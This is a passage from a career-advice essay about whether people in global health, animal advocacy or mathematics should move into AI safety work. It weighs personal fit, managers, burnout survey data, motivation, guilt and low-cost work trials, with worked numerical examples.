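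Daniel and Todd found that in some fields even predicted performance, as measured by scientific citations and awards, is far higher for a few people than for the rest. They found no direct evidence either way for typical jobs. The malaria manager should therefore be wary of assuming that she is three times as effective as her peers, or that she would be a tenth as effective as a typical person in AI safety operations. Her record with nets and budgets is some evidence of how she compares with her peers, and there is little reason to expect her to be that much less effective in a job that uses the same skills.

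Predicting who will do well in AI safety research is harder, partly because researchers disagree about what good work is. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an older article on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, says he thinks most people working on making AI systems safe consider a lot of their colleagues' work useless at best. If so, a supervisor's praise is weaker evidence of good work than a count of the children who slept under bed nets. But he has also seen people come from fields such as physics and succeed extremely quickly. So a lack of experience in AI is a poor reason for the mathematics student to conclude that she would be bad at safety research.

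### Managers and waiting for a better job

How well someone does in a job also depends on who else works there. In an interview 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra said she had spent about nine years at what is now Coefficient Giving, mostly writing long reports on when and how AI might become dangerous. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation could not pay the grants it had promised to hundreds of people. Cotra helped with the emergency and made about 50 grants in six weeks.

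In late 2023 she took charge of the funder's grants for technical AI safety. She wanted to understand each line of research well enough to defend it against critics, which made it hard to give out a lot of money quickly. Around the same time Karnofsky, her manager, who used to argue with her about her ideas, left the organisation. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. They let her run the programme her own way, but she felt lonely. She also found it hard to hire and manage people, and by mid-2024 she was burnt out.

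After four months off, she came back to advise a new director, who needed her answers and used them. She worked more than she had just before the break, but it felt easier. She concluded that "the literal person you're reporting to, matters a huge amount", and that she had underrated such mundane things when thinking about her career.

The cause and the employer were the same throughout, so neither can explain why she did so much better. But her duties had changed along with her manager, and she had rested, so we can't tell from her experience how much the manager contributed. She didn't claim that a good manager matters more than the right cause, and whether one does depends on *R*. If a good manager would make the campaigner twice as productive, having one in his new job halves the *R* he needs, from 4 to 2 for research. That could decide whether he should move if the two causes do similar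 amounts of good, but not if one does a hundred times as much good as the other.

Evidence from animal groups is similar. Faunalytics' *The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada* surveyed 161 advocates and found that problems with leadership were the most common reason for leaving an organisation, cited by 40%, while 21% cited burnout. Among paid advocates, the strongest predictor of wanting to stay in the movement was whether the demands of the job were reasonable, followed by how well their skills and values fitted the organisation. Satisfaction with pay came sixth. The survey measured people's intentions and didn't test whether those who fitted better also achieved more.

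AI safety organisations can have bad managers too. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 essay by someone who had spent the summer at a San Francisco Bay Area residency for newcomers, describes residents who were surprised by how badly some senior colleagues communicated. Some of these colleagues were excellent in a crisis but unreliable at following through on ordinary tasks. The writer suspects that because the stakes are so high, the field rewards people for handling emergencies and undervalues routine management. People who come from a well-run office are likely to notice the difference. The malaria manager should ask to speak to people who have worked for her prospective boss.

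Karnofsky thinks it is bad "to rush into a mediocre fit" with an AI job, and better, if necessary, to stay out while building skills and waiting for a great fit. When he wrote this, he gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within about 15 years. Waiting has a bigger downside now that many people expect it sooner.

Even so, waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose the manager could start now in a job where she would be half as effective as a typical worker, or wait for one where she would match a typical worker. If the work matters only until transformative AI arrives in five years, she does more for AI safety by waiting as long as the better job comes within two and a half years. She also keeps saving lives in the meantime. But the better job may never come, and if there is only an even chance of it, she does less for AI safety in expectation by waiting, however soon it might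 come. She might also find the better job by taking the mediocre one first, since she would meet the people who hire for such jobs.

Karnofsky has also argued for becoming excellent at something even if no high-impact organisation hires for it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he points out that people who excel get to know others who excel, and can persuade them to do a lot of good. The manager may already be in that position. If she is respected in global health, she could help AI safety without moving herself, by introducing two or three first-rate colleagues to it.

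### Burnout and mental health in the three fields

The manager's own happiness matters too, and it affects how long she will stay in a job. Suppose she would do 50% more good a year in AI safety than in her present job, but would burn out after three years and do nothing for the next two. Over five years she would achieve 4.5 years' worth of her present work, compared with five if she had stayed.

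The psychology writer Spencer Greenberg and his team surveyed people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and building effective altruism. He told 80,000 Hours about the results in an interview recorded in June 2026. Most respondents found the work psychologically difficult, and the median respondent reported six different problems:

- 68% had trouble switching off from work
- 60% secretly feared that they weren't good enough for their job
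- 59% had some experience of burnout
- 56% felt guilt
- 54% felt anxious or worried about their work

Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% thought the problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Only about 60 to 110 people answered each question. With 80 answers, the 59% figure could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction by chance. The bigger worry is that people chose whether to respond, and those who were struggling may have been more interested in a survey about psychological problems. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The published results also combine responses from AI safety and animal welfare, so they can't show whether the campaigner would feel worse after moving.

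There is more research on aid workers. In *The occurrence of and factors associated with mental ill-health amongst humanitarian aid* (2024), Cameron, McCauley and colleagues combined nine studies covering 3,619 people and estimated that 26% had burnout, 24% depression and 18% anxiety. The estimates for depression and anxiety are very uncertain, with ranges of 15 to 36% and 9 to 34%. In one of the studies, which followed the same group over time, 8.5% had burnout before they went abroad, 21% when they returned and 19% at a later check. This suggests that the work caused some of the burnout, although more than a quarter of the group had dropped out by the last check.

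Mental health results vary a lot between groups of aid workers. *The multilevel correlates, contributions, and consequences of leader humility in humanitarian aid* describes a sample of about 475 workers in which nobody had clinically significant burnout and 10% probably had major depression. Many participants in these studies worked in wars or after disasters, so they may have had a harder time than someone who runs a malaria programme in a peaceful district.

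The studies that Cameron and colleagues combined also predate the 2025 aid cuts. *Global Aid Cuts and Local Health Consequences in Nakivale Refugee Settlement, Uganda*, published in May 2026, reports interviews with health workers who had lost many colleagues. They had more patients, longer hours and duties outside their training. They could often diagnose an illness but had no medicine to treat it. If the manager's programme has suffered similar cuts, staying may be harder on her than the older figures suggest.

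| Group | People behind the burnout figure | Share with burnout | What counted as burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, animal welfare and related work | about 60–110 | 59% | Any experience of it |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 2,537 | 26% | A high score on a standard questionnaire |
| Paid animal advocates | 108 | about 25% | Agreeing with statements such as feeling overwhelmed |

The table doesn't show that burnout is twice as common in AI safety, because someone who was exhausted for a month three years ago could count in the first row but not in the second. Faunalytics also suspects that its results look better than the truth, because it reached too many well-off advocates and too few Black ones. Scarlet Spark's *When Advocates Thrive, Animals Win* describes a more recent survey of animal groups, with less encouraging results. Of the 202 people from 87 organisations who replied, only 31% found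 their workload manageable, though 87% felt fairly treated. Scarlet Spark advises animal groups on how to manage staff, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

The 2022 survey of effective altruists provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between causes. According to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a May 2025 article by two members of the movement's community health team, most respondents thought their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. There was no significant difference between those who focused on people and animals alive now and those who focused on the long term. But people who had left the movement because it made them miserable were unlikely to take the survey, and concern about AI has grown since 2022. An earlier survey, reported in *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, had 352 responses, but it was aimed at people who were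 struggling, so it can't show how common their problems are.

One critic doubted that working on human extinction is unusually distressing, and compared Greenberg's figures with surveys of young academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. The critic suspected that stress in AI safety has the same ordinary causes as in academia, such as short contracts, repeated applications and competition for status. Another person replied that academia is a low standard for comparison, since academics' mental health is notoriously poor.

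If the critic is right, the manager can protect herself by looking for a permanent post with reasonable hours, but that won't be enough if the subject itself wears people down. The newcomer who wrote about the Bay Area residency thought both played a part. One resident burned out quickly, and the workload alone didn't seem to explain it. People talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties, so residents couldn't get away from it. That problem at least is easy to avoid, because someone who takes an AI safety job doesn't have to live with colleagues or give up old friends.

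### Caring about particular beings, and feeling guilty

The campaigner took up his work because he cares about animals. If he would work less hard on AI legislation, his estimate of *b* should reflect that. Suppose he would be a typical worker if fully motivated, but would do a third less work if he were no longer helping hens. His *b* then falls from 1 to 0.67, and the *R* he needs rises from 2 to 3. This is a modest change, but it would be much larger if he lost interest completely and quit after a year.

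People can't always predict how they will feel. Interest can follow skill, as Todd argued from Jess Whittlestone's career. Cotra had believed that she cared only about helping others as much as possible, but during her break she realised that she also needed deep intellectual work and an unusually open culture, and that both had become rarer in her job. The campaigner could ask which parts of his work he looks forward to. He may enjoy lobbying for AI laws just as much if he mostly enjoys persuading reluctant executives, but probably won't if he relies on watching hens walk out of a barn to keep him going.

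Animal advocates face the same issue within their own cause. There are far more shrimps than hens, but some advocates find it hard to feel much for shrimps. Career advisers in the movement suggest that people ask themselves whether they could stay highly motivated for years to help animals they don't naturally bond with.

Guilt is a less reliable guide. Feeling guilty about staying in global health doesn't show that someone would be good at AI safety work, and the guilt may not go away if she moves. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that people who work on existential risk can feel that every evening of board games is time taken from preventing a disaster. She admitted that she wanted to work harder partly so that other people would admire her. Greenberg thinks that communities can slip into competing over who works hardest, even though nobody wants this. He compares it to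 sprinting for a whole race, which leads to injury rather than victory.

Karnofsky also advises against working extreme hours because the stakes are high. He recommends finding a good job and working about as hard as one would at any other. He thinks how much good people do depends on how they choose a job, how good they are at it and how sound their judgment is, and that devoting themselves entirely to one goal damages both their judgment and their health. He says he bases this on what he has seen happen to people. That is weaker evidence than a controlled study, but following the advice has little downside.

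Career advice can put pressure on people. A former adviser at 80,000 Hours lists several mistakes people make, including constantly considering other careers, overthinking the choice and refusing to think for themselves. The essay on newcomers to AI safety describes how a career decision can turn into "a referendum on whether you're doing enough with your life." The malaria manager, whose work already saves lives, could set a date to decide and then not revisit the decision for a couple of years unless something important changes.

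Some people would refuse to give up their happiness for a job even if it did more good. Their refusal rests on the view that morality leaves people some room for their own lives. It can't rest on adding up everyone's welfare, because if the job would save 250 lives, one person's unhappiness is small by comparison. Many effective altruists accept that view in practice. Near the end of her break, Cotra planned to write independently for a while because she wanted to, though she thought something else might do more good. The manager may also have a partner with a job, children at school, or parents to look after. Karnofsky noted that most AI safety jobs were in the United States and Britain, so the manager might have to move her family to another continent.

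### Cheap tests of fit

People can learn a lot about their fit before they commit to a move. Suppose the manager thinks she has a 40% chance of being as effective as a typical AI safety worker and a 60% chance of being only a fifth as effective. If *R* is 6, she would do 6 units of good a year in the first case and 1.2 in the second, compared with 3 in her present job. She could try the work during three months of unpaid leave, and the trial would have an 80% chance of correctly showing which case she is in.

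| | Units of good over five years |
|---|---|
| Stays without a trial | 15.0 |
| Moves at once | 15.6 |
| Tries for three months, then decides | 17.8 |

The trial is worth doing even if she achieves nothing in those three months and the result is wrong one time in five. If *R* were 300, she would do more good by moving to AI safety whatever the result, so the trial could only help her choose among AI safety jobs. Trials are most valuable to people who think the causes are fairly close in value and don't know how good they would be at AI safety work.

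She can start with steps that take little time or money. Karnofsky suggests reading job advertisements and asking people in those jobs what they do all day. An introductory course takes a few weeks of evenings and shows whether the subject holds her interest, though reading about AI policy is very different from running a policy organisation. A small project is closer to the job. She could draft a budget for a new AI safety group, and the campaigner could write to ten legislators about an AI bill and see how many reply. The student could spend a month repeating a published experiment. Each of them would benefit from asking somebody who hires for such work to judge the result.

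Regular volunteering, such as half a day a week for several months, gives a better idea of whether the interest lasts. It also shows what colleagues are like when nothing is urgent. A paid work trial is better still, because it tests the manager and the team as well as the applicant. When Cotra was deciding what to do next, she did a trial at the nonprofit METR and considered the rhythm of the work and how it felt to be around the people. She then took a job there.

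People who plan a longer trial should make sure they can return to their jobs. Cotra was glad that she had taken leave in 2024 instead of resigning, because she could recover first and look for a new job later. The resident who burned out had been fairly sure of wanting to make a major life change for AI safety, but found within a summer that this was wrong. The malaria manager could ask her employer for a written right to return, and could take her leave just after the rains, when the nets and medicine have already reached the villages. Before she goes, she should write down what would persuade her to move, such as a job offer from the people she works with during the trial, and what would persuade her to return to her old job.
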